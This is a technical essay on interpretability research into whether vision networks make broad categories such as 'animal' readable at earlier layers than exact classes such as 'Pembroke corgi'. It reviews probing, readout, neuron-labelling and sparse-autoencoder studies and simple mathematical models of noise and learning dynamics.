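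This second experiment is less decisive than it seems. The right class already ranked first in the copied activation, and both pictures led to that class, so it would probably stay first whether or not the network contains a switch.

A network can narrow its answer from "dog" to "Pembroke" even though first place is the first position in the ranking to settle. For example, all the dogs could rise to the top by block 8 in no stable order. Pembroke could then take first place for good at block 9, Cardigan could take second at block 10, and the other breeds could keep swapping places until the end. The settling layers show only when exact positions stop changing, so they would not show the earlier rise of the dogs as a group.

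The total probability of all dog breeds except the correct one, measured at each block, would distinguish narrowing from a direct jump. If the network narrows its answer, this total should rise and then fall as the correct breed becomes more probable. In the corgi example, it goes from 0.15 to 0.56, then to 0.41 and finally 0.12. If the network jumped directly to Pembroke, the total would never be much higher than under a uniform guess. Each picture has to be checked separately, because an average could show the same rise and fall without any narrowing. Repeating the measurement with random groups of classes that include the correct one would show how much rise and fall to expect without any special role for dogs.

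ImageNet's validation pictures would suit this test better than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class but no breeds, so it provides no correct breed to compare with the final answer. The tuned lens may also be unsuitable. Lioubashevski and colleagues object that a translator trained to reproduce the final answer could hide changes among the lower-ranked classes, and at block 8 those classes hold nearly all of the dogs' probability.

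### Following single pictures

Researchers tracked a network's answers for single pictures across its layers before Vilas and colleagues introduced the output-head readout for vision transformers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) added classifiers at intermediate points of four kinds of network trained on three image tasks. Processing could stop as soon as one of these classifiers was confident enough, which cut average computation by more than half and preserved accuracy.

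But for half of the pictures that the full networks got wrong, an earlier classifier had given the right answer. So the first layer at which the correct class appears can be a poor guide to when the network has settled on it. Having several classifiers also gives a fair chance that one will be right by luck. The 50% figure doesn't distinguish a Pembroke corgi mislabelled as a Cardigan from one mislabelled as a fire engine, so we can't tell how often the final answer stayed in the right broad category.

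Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this problem because the answer has to stay the same until the end. It also uses neighbouring pictures instead of E. In ResNet18, the average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the narrowest classes, which fits the idea that fine distinctions settle late. But it also has ten times as many classes as the others, so its greater depth could come from the narrower classes, the larger number of them, or both.

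Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 networks on different random portions of the data. For pictures with a low prediction depth, the networks' predictions matched more often and were more often correct. Networks also tended to learn these pictures early in training. The depth at which a prediction settles therefore seems to depend on the picture as well as the category.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (June 2026) applied the output head to the class token at successive blocks of ViT-B/16 as it processed blurred and noisy photographs. They fine-tuned several copies of the network, each on 10,000 pictures with one kind and strength of corruption, and recorded the first block at which the correct class ranked first. On corrupted pictures, the correct class ranked first at an earlier block in the copies fine-tuned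 on that kind of corruption than in the original network, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise.

This measure uses the first block at which the correct class comes top, even if another class overtakes it later. Gao and colleagues also left out pictures for which the correct class never came top at any block, so each network's average covers a different set of pictures. The copies trained on blur got more blurred pictures right, so their averages probably include more difficult pictures, which would tend to make the correct class come top later. The true difference may therefore be larger than the reported one. But if the extra training also changed the class matrix, part of the difference may come from a better match between the matrix and the middle blocks.

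Gao and colleagues tracked only the exact class, but their accuracy figures are also relevant to broad categories. On blurred pictures, the original network ranked the correct class first 64.9% of the time and in the top ten 90.3% of the time. Training on the strongest blur raised these figures to 75.3% and 95.4%, so the gain was about twice as large for first place as for the top ten. This would make sense if blur mainly hides the details that separate similar classes and the network can still identify the broad category. Confirming this would require checking whether the other classes in the top ten belong to the correct broad category.

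### Patch readouts that fail in accurate networks

All these measurements assume that a class's score in the middle of the network means roughly what it means at the end. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli argued in *The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026) that this can't be taken for granted for image tokens. They applied the output head to every patch and calculated the share of pictures in which the correct class's average score was higher on the object than on the background.

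In an ordinary ViT-B/16, the object scored higher than its surroundings in 98.4% of pictures. But in DeiT-S/16, a smaller transformer with a different training procedure, it scored higher in only 1.4%. For a picture of an elephant, DeiT's patch readout would typically give "elephant" a higher score on the surroundings than on the animal. ViT-B/16 networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization showed a similar reversal, with the object scoring higher in only 6.4% of pictures. All of these networks classified pictures accurately, so poor classification doesn't explain the reversal.

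Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial pictures, each with one meaningful patch on a background of noise. The contrast between the patch and the noise affected whether the readout was reversed, but even with identical data, different random starts could lead to opposite results.

They then proved that the outputs alone don't determine the patch readout. Their proof uses a toy transformer with one attention step, whose weights include an adjustable number α. The toy gives the same class scores, which are the best possible, for any α above 0 and any α of −1 or below. The object's patch scores higher on average than the background when α is positive and lower when α is negative, and the difference disappears as α grows very large in either direction. A reversal could leave the output unchanged if patches stored the evidence for a class with its sign flipped and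 the attention step flipped it back on the way to the class token.

The proof covers a very simple network and doesn't predict how any real one will turn out, but it shows that good classification doesn't guarantee readable patches. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) give a practical example, comparing networks that differ only in how they encode each patch's position. Their encoding restricts most attention heads to one direction, and its best version was about one percentage point more accurate on ImageNet than the best network with a rival encoding. When they used the patch readouts to outline objects, the difference was at least 22% on a standard measure of overlap.

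DINOv2-L/14 is the most troubling case for broad categories. This large version of DINOv2 got a classification head only after its label-free training. Schaffer and colleagues split its results into animals and everything else. In the second-to-last layer, the readout was reversed for animals and showed no clear difference between object and background for other pictures. In the last layer, animals showed no clear difference and other pictures showed the expected pattern. A researcher comparing the two groups' patch readouts might conclude that the network recognises artifacts before animals, when the difference could come entirely from how well the output head reads each group.

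This problem doesn't affect the class token in the last block of an ordinary classifier, because training applies the matrix to it directly. The proof doesn't cover middle blocks such as block 8, but the problem could occur there, because the usual training objective doesn't require those blocks to store "Pembroke", or dogs in general, in a form that the final matrix can decode. If a linear probe detects "dog" at a block where the output head doesn't, the information may be present in a form that the output head can't decode until later blocks convert it.

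## What single neurons and learned sparse features respond to

Probes, density peaks and the output head all use a layer's whole activation. Researchers can also study its single entries, called neurons or units, by checking which pictures give each one a high value. In the early layers of most networks, the interpretable neurons respond mainly to colours and textures, and neurons for animals or objects become common only in later layers. Yet a linear probe on the earliest ResNet-18 layer that Malashin and colleagues tested sorted pictures into three broad groups with 73.2% accuracy, far better than guessing.

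These findings don't conflict, because a probe can add up many neurons that are almost useless individually. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, and each responds slightly more strongly to animals than to artifacts. The difference is a tenth of a standard deviation of the neuron's responses. With equal numbers of animals and artifacts and bell-shaped responses, adding up n neurons gives an accuracy of

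Φ(0.1 × √n / 2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. One neuron is right 52% of the time, and all 768 together are right 92% of the time. Nobody inspecting the neurons individually would call any of them an animal neuron.

The formula assumes that the neurons' random variation is independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, the accuracy of the sum would drop from 92% to 68%. Real neurons share a lot of variation, since a dark picture affects many of them at once. A trained probe can cancel some of this shared variation by giving neurons different weights.

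A late layer can also separate animals from everything else perfectly without having an animal neuron. For example, if it had one clean neuron for each of the 118 dog breeds and none for "dog", a probe could detect dogs by adding up the 118 activations. So if no neuron responds to a category as a whole, that is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent the category.

### Response maps in GoogLeNet

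In 2017, Alsallakh and colleagues built a tool that shows how every neuron in a layer responds to every class. It averages each neuron's responses over all the pictures of a class and draws the averages as a heatmap, with one row per class, ordered by the ImageNet hierarchy. A neuron that responds to birds would appear as a bright band across the bird rows.

To find the best neurons for a group G, they ranked each neuron N by

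R = Q₁/₄(responses to pictures in G) / Q₃/₄(responses to all other pictures)

R is the value that three quarters of the group's pictures exceed, divided by the value that three quarters of the other pictures stay below. If a neuron's response is above 6 for three quarters of the wheeled vehicles and below 2 for three quarters of everything else, R is 3.

Alsallakh and colleagues used this ranking to compare the first and sixth of GoogLeNet's nine inception modules (blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side). In the first module, no neuron was specific to wheeled vehicles, and even the best-ranked ones could separate only broader groups. In the sixth, the best-ranked neurons separated wheeled vehicles from other classes. This fits an order from broad to narrow in single neurons as well as in whole layers. But the comparison covers only one group at two depths, and they don't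 report how cleanly the early neurons separated the broader groups.

A neuron with a high R isn't necessarily specific, because R ignores the quarter of the other pictures that the neuron responds to most strongly. A wheeled-vehicle neuron that responded just as strongly to every dog would still have a high R, since dogs make up only about 12% of the pictures. The heatmap would show the responses to dogs, as it did the responses of some vehicle neurons to mammals in a similar pose.

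For some groups, such as devices, they found no neuron that responded very differently to pictures from the group than to other pictures. They think this is because devices vary so much that the network develops features for individual classes instead. If so, the network can have neurons for exact classes without ever having one for the broad category that contains them.

### Labelling neurons with words

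In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used a program to label neurons, because checking thousands by eye is slow. They studied four vision transformers that had the same architecture, 12 blocks with 768 neurons each, but were trained differently. One learned from ImageNet-21k labels, DINOv2 learned without labels, and a third learned to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. The fourth was the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

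The labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, also relies on CLIP, which turns both pictures and words into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 pictures.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and the program records every neuron's response.
3. For each neuron, the program takes the set B of pictures with the strongest responses and chooses the word c with the highest value of log E[p(c | B)] − λ·log p(c).

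The first term is high if the word fits the neuron's top pictures. The second term lowers the score of words that fit pictures in general, and λ sets how much. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer.

In all four networks, colours were the most common kind of label in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In the supervised network's first layer, 19 neurons had the label "green". Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects and organisms in the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started below 100 and roughly doubled. A ResNet50, which is a convolutional network, went through a similar sequence, even though its early filters can't combine information from the whole picture the way a transformer's attention can in its first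 block.

But these results can't show whether broad categories come before exact classes. Dorszewski and colleagues used two chatbots to help sort the labels into nine categories, and the category "natural elements and organisms" includes both "plant" and "elephant". "Plant" is one of the broadest categories in WordNet, while "elephant" is only a step or so above an ImageNet class. The curve for this category could look the same whether the early organism neurons all had labels like "plant" and the late ones all had labels like "elephant", or the other way around.

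Their experiment with birds has the same problem. They trained three of the transformers further on 200 bird species, and the share of organism neurons rose only slightly. Neurons could have switched from responding to birds in general to responding to particular kinds of bird without changing that share.

The word list and the scoring formula also bias the labels toward certain levels. A list of common words probably lacks most breed names, so a neuron that responds to Pembrokes might be labelled "dog" or "corgi". But the second term of the formula penalises "animal" more than "dog", because "animal" fits more pictures. The program also uses only the strongest responses, so a neuron that responds to all animals but most strongly to dogs could be labelled "dog". Dorszewski and colleagues published the label of every neuron, so sorting the labels by their height in WordNet would be easy, but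 these biases would remain.

### Learned features in place of neurons

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these concepts. It rewrites a layer's activation x as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

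x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each picture from few features. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features. Training requires no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

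*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares learned sparse features with ordinary neurons. Raters who didn't know which was which, including 16 people from outside the field, found the features easier to interpret at every layer. The middle layers were generally harder to interpret than the early and late ones, because many of their features respond to things like the narrow space between two objects. Unfortunately, the middle layers are also where one would most want to look for "animal". One feature in layer 5 of the supervised transformer responds to the foreheads of many different animals, so it could contribute to an "animal" readout without representing the category itself.

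The same paper traces which features contribute most to the final score for one picture of a Granny Smith, a green apple with its own ImageNet class. Features for green dominate the top three in each layer from 0 to 5. A feature for round shapes enters the top three at layer 6, one for round fruits at layer 8 and one for Granny Smiths at layer 9. Here a broad group comes before the exact class, but "round fruits" is a visual group and not a WordNet category. The example also covers only one picture, and broader features such as "food" could be active outside the top three.

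A more systematic comparison measures how many influential features two pictures share, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. Pictures of the same class share more features in later layers than in earlier ones, while pictures of different classes share few at any depth. The comparison doesn't distinguish between different-class pairs in the same broad category, such as a Pembroke and a Cardigan corgi, and unrelated pairs. If broad categories came first, a Pembroke and a Cardigan should share nearly as many features as two Pembrokes in the middle layers, but fewer than two Pembrokes in the later layers.

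### Ontological coverage in DINOv2

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether features match WordNet's groups. They used ImageNet pictures to train a separate sparse autoencoder on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. Each autoencoder had 12,288 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the class token.

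For each feature, they listed the classes C on which it is active and found the smallest WordNet group h that contains them all. They call h the lowest common hypernym, a hypernym being a more general term. Two measures follow from it. The height is the average number of steps from the classes in C up to h, so a feature for Pembrokes and Cardigans has a height of 1, because both are one step below "corgi". The ontological coverage is the share of the group's classes that the feature includes:

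coverage = |C| / |L(h)|

where L(h) is the set of all ImageNet classes under h. Apart from the seven birds, the features in this table are invented.

| Classes on which the feature is active | Smallest group that contains them | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pembroke | Pembroke | 1 |
| Pembroke, Cardigan | Corgi | 2/2 = 1 |
| 7 kinds of bird | Bird | 7/59 = 0.119 |
| All 118 dogs | Dog | 118/118 = 1 |
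| All 118 dogs and the fire engine | Nearly all classes | About 0.12 |

A feature for a single class always has a coverage of 1, so high coverage alone doesn't indicate a broad category. The measure is also very sensitive to stray classes. A feature that responds to every dog class and also to the fire engine class gets about the same coverage as a bird feature that misses 52 of the 59 bird classes. Olson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and therefore look at coverage and height together.

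DINOv2's early layers had almost no active features, and a linear classifier trained on their class tokens could not identify the classes. Those layers may still hold information about the picture in their image tokens, which this study didn't examine. The class token has to gather its information from those tokens.

At layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. The feature for seven kinds of bird was an exception. Features with high coverage became more common in later layers. At layer 36, 90 features were active on more than one class and covered their group completely. These groups included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

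In this model, features for single classes appear well before most of the clean features for groups. We would expect the opposite order if each broad category first had its own feature, which later layers divided into exact classes. But the groups that Olson and colleagues name are all much narrower than "animal". The whale group, for example, contains only the killer whale and the grey whale. An "animal" feature with full coverage would have to be active on all 398 animal classes and nothing else. The layer 24 features that respond to many dissimilar classes might also support an "animal" readout when combined, as weak neurons can.

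Olson and colleagues write in their discussion that early layers align more strongly with the hierarchy, but their own results show the reverse. The statement is probably a mistake and is not good evidence that broad categories come first.

DINOv2 is also not a classifier, and its training never required the last layers to separate a killer whale from a grey whale. That may be why some of its late features respond similarly to both. Ben-Shaul and colleagues found a similar pattern in the self-supervised network they probed, whose late layers represented superclasses increasingly well relative to exact classes. A network trained on the 1,000 classes might have fewer late features that respond similarly to different classes.

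*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, a longer paper by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), repeats the analysis and compares the learned features with random vectors and the original neurons. Over all 40 layers, 479 of the 491,520 learned features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 neurons. About 60 neurons would have reached this level at the learned features' rate, and fewer than one at the random vectors' rate. By this measure, DINOv2's neurons match WordNet groups no better than random directions do.

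Learned features cover a whole WordNet group clearly more often than random vectors do, but only about one in a thousand does so. Olson and colleagues present these 479 as features for broader concepts. If the count includes any single-class features, which always have full coverage, the number of broader features is smaller. The comparison with random vectors also doesn't replace a random-group control, which would shuffle the 1,000 classes among their places in WordNet and count how many of the same features still covered a whole group.

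### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

A sparse autoencoder can also fail to find a broad feature that the layer does contain. Suppose a layer represents a Pembroke as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "Pembroke" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If its Pembroke feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the dog feature stays off for Pembrokes, an effect researchers call absorption.

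Absorption lowers ontological coverage. If 50 of the 118 breeds had features that absorbed "dog", the dog feature would be active on only 68 breeds, for a coverage of 0.58, even though the layer represented every dog as a dog. But absorption probably doesn't explain why Olson and colleagues found so few group features at layer 24. They found more in later layers, where absorption should be at least as strong because exact classes are clearer.

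Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested how well learned features form a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. They compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a model that processes both pictures and text. For most of the autoencoders, they built the hierarchy from the features' activations. They made one feature the parent of another if the first was active in at least about 90% of the cases where the second was, giving stronger activations more weight.

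They then checked whether parent features were more general than their children, whether children of the same parent were similar, and whether parent and child were active together as expected. A "bird" feature should be active whenever a "hen" feature is, and it should generally get stronger as the evidence for a hen does.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. With an ordinary autoencoder on CLIP, about a third of the 6,144 features were part of the hierarchy, and only about 80 were at the third level or deeper. A version trained with several limits on the number of active features had 1,147 at those levels. One of its groups contained birds, with chickens below them and roosters, hens and eggs below those. The bird group also included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another group combined swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", which reflects CLIP's training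 on captions more than the content of the images.

Grandien and colleagues found that absorption was a problem throughout. In its usual form, the specific feature switches the general one off. In a milder form, both are on, but the general feature weakens as the specific one strengthens. Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder made parent and child features active together more consistently, but the parents were often no more general than their children.

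The overall pattern was similar for all three models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute it more to how people train sparse autoencoders than to the models. A missing "animal" feature may therefore be due more to the autoencoder than to the layer. The levels in their experiment describe how general a feature is, and all the features come from a single point in each model, so the experiment can't show whether general features appear at earlier layers than specific ones.

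### Specific objects first, settings later

A July 2026 result looks like a direct counterexample to the idea that broad categories come first. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network whose first-layer neurons respond to specific objects, such as eggnog. One second-layer neuron responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which all fasten or link things. Third-layer neurons respond to settings, such as water in the background, whatever the main object is.

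The network uses forward-forward training, in which each layer has its own objective and no error signal passes back from later layers. During training, each layer receives pairs of pictures and learns to respond strongly if both belong to the same coarse category and weakly if they don't. For ImageNet, the network uses around 300 coarse categories, each with its own group of neurons.

But the three layers receive the finished output of CLIP's image network rather than pixels, and that output already contains a great deal of information about specific objects. A neuron for eggnog in the first of these layers therefore doesn't show that eggnog becomes readable before "food" inside CLIP. The training also rewards similar responses to different members of a coarse category, which could by itself make the later layers less specific.

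The evidence for the order is also weak, because Tang and colleagues base it on looking at examples. They had two language models check whether descriptions of 430 neurons fitted the pictures that activated them most, and the descriptions fitted about 83% of the time. This supports the descriptions of individual neurons, but it doesn't measure whether neurons become more general from one layer to the next. They also chose neurons whose most activating pictures were similar, so the rest may be harder to describe.

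A setting is also broader than an object only in that it covers more of the picture. The category "kitchen" doesn't include kettles the way "animal" includes corgis. Finding water after eggnog therefore doesn't show whether "animal" comes before or after "Pembroke".

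## Why broad categories could become readable first

In most probing and clustering results for networks trained with labels, the coarse category becomes readable at an earlier layer than the exact class. A stage that detects animals and sends the result to later layers would produce this order. A much simpler process, in which each layer just makes pictures of the same class a little more alike, would also produce it.

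### Two distances and one level of noise

Suppose a classifier has only four classes: Pembroke corgi, Cardigan corgi, fire engine and ambulance. Each class has a mean, the average activation of its pictures in a given layer. The four means form a rectangle. The two corgi means are a distance d apart, as are the two vehicle means, and a larger distance D separates the corgi side from the vehicle side. Individual pictures are normally distributed around their class mean, with standard deviation s in every direction.

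This scatter is the noise in the model, although it doesn't have to be random. Photographs of Pembrokes differ in pose, lighting and background, and a layer lowers s by making its activations depend less on these differences. Shrinking all distances by the same factor would not change accuracy, which depends only on the ratios D/s and d/s.

The best linear readout for "corgi or vehicle" puts its boundary halfway between the two groups. It makes a mistake when noise carries a picture more than D/2 towards the other group, so its accuracy is

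Φ(D / 2s)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below the given value. By the same argument, the accuracy for "Pembroke or Cardigan" is Φ(d / 2s). The table uses D = 4 and d = 1.

| Noise s | Corgi or vehicle | Pembroke or Cardigan | Exact class out of four | Density peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4 |

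If three successive layers had these noise levels, the corrected coarse scores would be 0.38, 0.95 and 1, and the corrected scores for the two corgis would be 0.10, 0.40 and 1. With a threshold of one half, the coarse category emerges at the second layer and the breed at the third. The gap comes from the distances, which require noise to be four times lower for the breeds than for the groups to reach the same accuracy. The odds of guessing correctly are the same for both questions, since each has two possible answers.

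No layer in this model treats the coarse category specially. Deleting the coordinate that separates corgis from vehicles would not change how accurately the model distinguishes Pembroke from Cardigan corgis.

The model also passes the random-group control. Grouping Pembroke with fire engine and Cardigan with ambulance leaves only the short side of the rectangle between the two groups, so the accuracy is the same as for the two breeds. The other mixed grouping pairs opposite corners, and no straight boundary can separate the two pairs. So if real groups become readable before random ones, that shows that related classes lie close together, but not that the network has a stage for detecting the group.

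### What falling noise can and can't explain

Falling noise as an explanation fits several of the measurements. Even at the highest noise level, the readout distinguishes the two corgis better than chance. Similarly, a probe on the first block of ResNet-50 already classified 6% of pictures into the correct exact class. Accuracy rises gradually for both broad and exact categories, as it did for Doimo's linear probes.

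The last column of the table is more surprising because it shows that a smooth process can produce sudden changes in the number of peaks. Two equal bell-shaped clouds merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. As s falls steadily, the one peak splits into two when s drops below 2, and the two split into four when s drops below 0.5. Doimo and colleagues saw the same order in ResNet152, where peaks for broad categories appeared before peaks for single classes. The model doesn't explain why nearly half of a picture's nearest neighbours changed in a single step in ResNet152, unless the noise also dropped sharply at that point.

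The order depends on D being larger than d, and some ImageNet groups are more spread out than others. Devices look so different from one another that Alsallakh and colleagues found no neurons that responded to the group as a whole. If the members of a group are 4 apart and the group is 1 away from its neighbour, the middle two columns of the table swap, and the exact classes become readable first.

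Real layers also move the means. If the means stayed fixed while the noise fell, accuracy could only rise for both exact classes and superclasses. In the self-supervised network that Ben-Shaul and colleagues probed, however, accuracy on exact classes fell in the last layers, while superclass accuracy kept improving relative to it. For the model to reproduce this pattern, d would have to shrink faster than the noise.

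Ben-Shaul and colleagues also have more direct evidence that class means move, though during training rather than across layers. As training went on, their network clustered pictures better by meaningful labels than by arbitrary ones. This improvement came entirely from larger distances between the means of the meaningful classes, while the spread within those classes, relative to the spread within arbitrary ones, stayed fairly constant. Where the means end up also depends on the training labels. According to *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, a network trained on four coarse labels organises its activations differently, and not just less finely, than one trained on 1,000 classes.

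### Class separation from layer to layer

Researchers have measured the balance of noise and distance at each layer, mostly in work on neural collapse. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in training, once a classifier makes no more mistakes on its training pictures. In the last layer before the output, all the pictures of a class converge on their class mean, and the class means become equally far apart. For a pair of classes, one can measure how far this has gone with

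V = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2·‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared distances of each class's pictures from its mean. A low V means tight, well-separated classes.

In the four-class model, V is 16 times higher for Pembroke and Cardigan than for Pembroke and fire engine, because V depends on the square of the distance. Suppose each layer multiplies V by the same factor, as He and Su reported for small networks. If every layer halves V, Pembroke and Cardigan become as distinct as Pembroke and fire engine were four layers earlier. If every layer cuts V by 20%, the delay is about 12 layers. The number of layers between "animal" and "Pembroke" becoming readable would then depend only on how similar the breeds are and how much each layer reduces V.

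In 2025, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu's *Are all layers created equal* tested the constant factor on larger networks, using ResNets and Swin transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ResNet18 came close to it on CIFAR-10, but in general the later layers improved the separation faster than the early ones. In the deeper ResNets on the two CIFAR datasets, separation improved in the early layers, hardly changed in the middle ones, and improved again at the end. The extra layers barely raised accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 went from 75.91% with ResNet50 to 76.01% with ResNet152.

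A plateau, a stretch of layers that do almost nothing, could widen the gap in emergence depth between broad groups and exact classes. If a network separates the broad groups before the plateau and the exact classes after it, every layer in the plateau adds to the gap. A gap of 20 layers might therefore reflect the number of idle layers more than any difference between the categories. The plateau didn't appear on ImageNet, however, where the classes are harder to separate, so it can't explain the gaps measured there.

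Neural collapse also conflicts with the noise model's fixed distances. If all class means end up equally far apart, Pembroke is as far from Cardigan as from the fire engine, and a real group has no advantage over a random one. To reach that state, the network has to push similar classes apart. Malashin and colleagues saw signs of this in ResNet-50, where the match between class distances and WordNet peaked midway through training and then declined. They interpret full collapse as the point where the last layer has lost all information about how the classes are related.

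If late layers push similar classes apart, the exact class should become easier to read more sharply near the end than it would from falling noise alone. A researcher could test this by calculating V separately for pairs of classes in the same group and pairs in different groups. If layers only reduce noise, the ratio between the two should be the same at every depth. If late layers also push similar classes apart, the ratio should fall towards 1. Zhou and colleagues added up V over all pairs of exact classes, so their results can't distinguish the two cases.

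### Why training finds the broad distinctions first

The noise model assumes that a trained network places breeds close together and animals far from artifacts. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain why learning would favour the broader distinction. They wanted to understand why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, and chose a network simple enough to solve exactly.

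The network receives the identity of an item, such as a canary, and learns to list its properties. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, so its prediction is

ŷ = W₂·W₁·x

where x identifies the item and W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices of weights. Their example has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. In the version here, all four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

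A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks this table of items and properties into independent distinctions. Each has a strength, called its singular value, which is larger if more items and properties vary together. For a distinction with singular value a, the time needed to learn it is

t = (τ / a)·ln(a / ε)

where τ sets the unit of time and ε is a small number, used both for the strength at the start and for the shortfall one accepts at the end. A network with a single matrix and no hidden layer needs t = τ·ln(a / ε) instead. The times below are in units of τ, with ε = 0.01.

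| Distinction | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals or plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

A network with a hidden layer learns the difference between animals and plants well before it learns to tell the canary from the salmon. This is because training corrects each of its two weight matrices in proportion to the current weights in the other. Both matrices start close to zero, so every distinction begins slowly and speeds up as it gets stronger, and distinctions with larger singular values grow faster. A network without a hidden layer lacks this feedback and learns everything at about the same time.

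After the network has learned to distinguish animals from plants, but before it can distinguish a canary from a salmon, it mistakenly gives both animals the average of their properties. Its prediction of whether a salmon can fly is then about halfway between no and yes, and returns to no only later. An image classifier at the same stage would recognize that a picture shows a corgi but give the two corgi breeds similar probabilities.

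The network takes as long to learn random groups as single items. The distinction that separates canary and oak from salmon and rose has a singular value of 1, so the network needs 4.6 units of time to learn it. This fits what Malashin and colleagues found in real classifiers, where accuracy on random groups rose together with accuracy on exact classes.

In the four-item example, the broad distinction has the larger singular value only if two items from the same group share more properties than two from different groups. Saxe and colleagues show that in hierarchies with more levels, the middle or narrowest categories can have the largest singular values if they differ enough from one another. A group like "devices" might therefore become readable late in training as well as late in the sequence of layers.

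### Order in training and order in depth

Real classifiers go through a similar sequence. After one epoch of training, Alsallakh and colleagues saw a division between natural objects and artifacts in AlexNet's errors. In the second epoch, the division became cleaner and smaller groups appeared within it. By the end of training, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups.

Malashin and colleagues found that all four architectures they trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer, learned broad groups before exact classes, as did a language model they trained to classify texts. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 needed about the same number of epochs to learn the broad groups, but ResNet-50 took longer to learn the exact classes. The researchers suggest that features shared by many classes are active more often and therefore train faster, which is an informal version of the argument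 about singular values. They also found that, early in training, accuracy on the broad groups depended on fine detail just as much as accuracy on exact classes did. This is evidence against the idea that networks learn broad groups first because blurry outlines are enough to recognise them.

Even if a network learns broad categories before fine ones during training, it doesn't necessarily represent the broad ones in earlier layers. The network that Saxe and colleagues analyzed has only one hidden layer, which contains every distinction once training is over.

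Alsallakh and colleagues proposed a link between the order in which categories emerge during training and their order across layers. They found that AlexNet's early layers settled within the first two epochs, and suggested that early-layer features were enough to separate the broad groups. Malashin and colleagues' probe results on ResNet-50 count against this explanation, at least for that network.

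### A model in which depth removes variation

Representations can also develop in a particular order across a network's layers without being learned in that order during training. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built artificial data called the random hierarchy model. Each class consists of a few high-level features, as a picture might consist of a face, a body and a background. Each of these consists of smaller features, such as eyes and ears, and so on down to the input. At every level, the same feature can be built in several interchangeable ways, called synonyms. The rules for building features are random, except that no combination of parts can stand for two different features.

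One of the paper's experiments used eight classes and three levels, with eight ways to build each feature from two parts. This gives 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible inputs. By the paper's formula, a deep network needs only about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 of them to learn the task. Two-layer networks needed a number that grew in proportion to the total number of possible inputs.

To see how the deep networks managed this, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced features with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activation changed:

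S = average ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f(x) is the layer's activation for an input, x′ is the same input with synonyms swapped in at one level, and y is an unrelated input. S is 0 if the swap doesn't change the activation and about 1 if it changes the activation as much as replacing the whole input would. Swaps at the lowest level no longer mattered from the second layer on, swaps at the next level from the third layer on, and so on. The network removes irrelevant variation one level at a time, which is one concrete way s can fall with depth.

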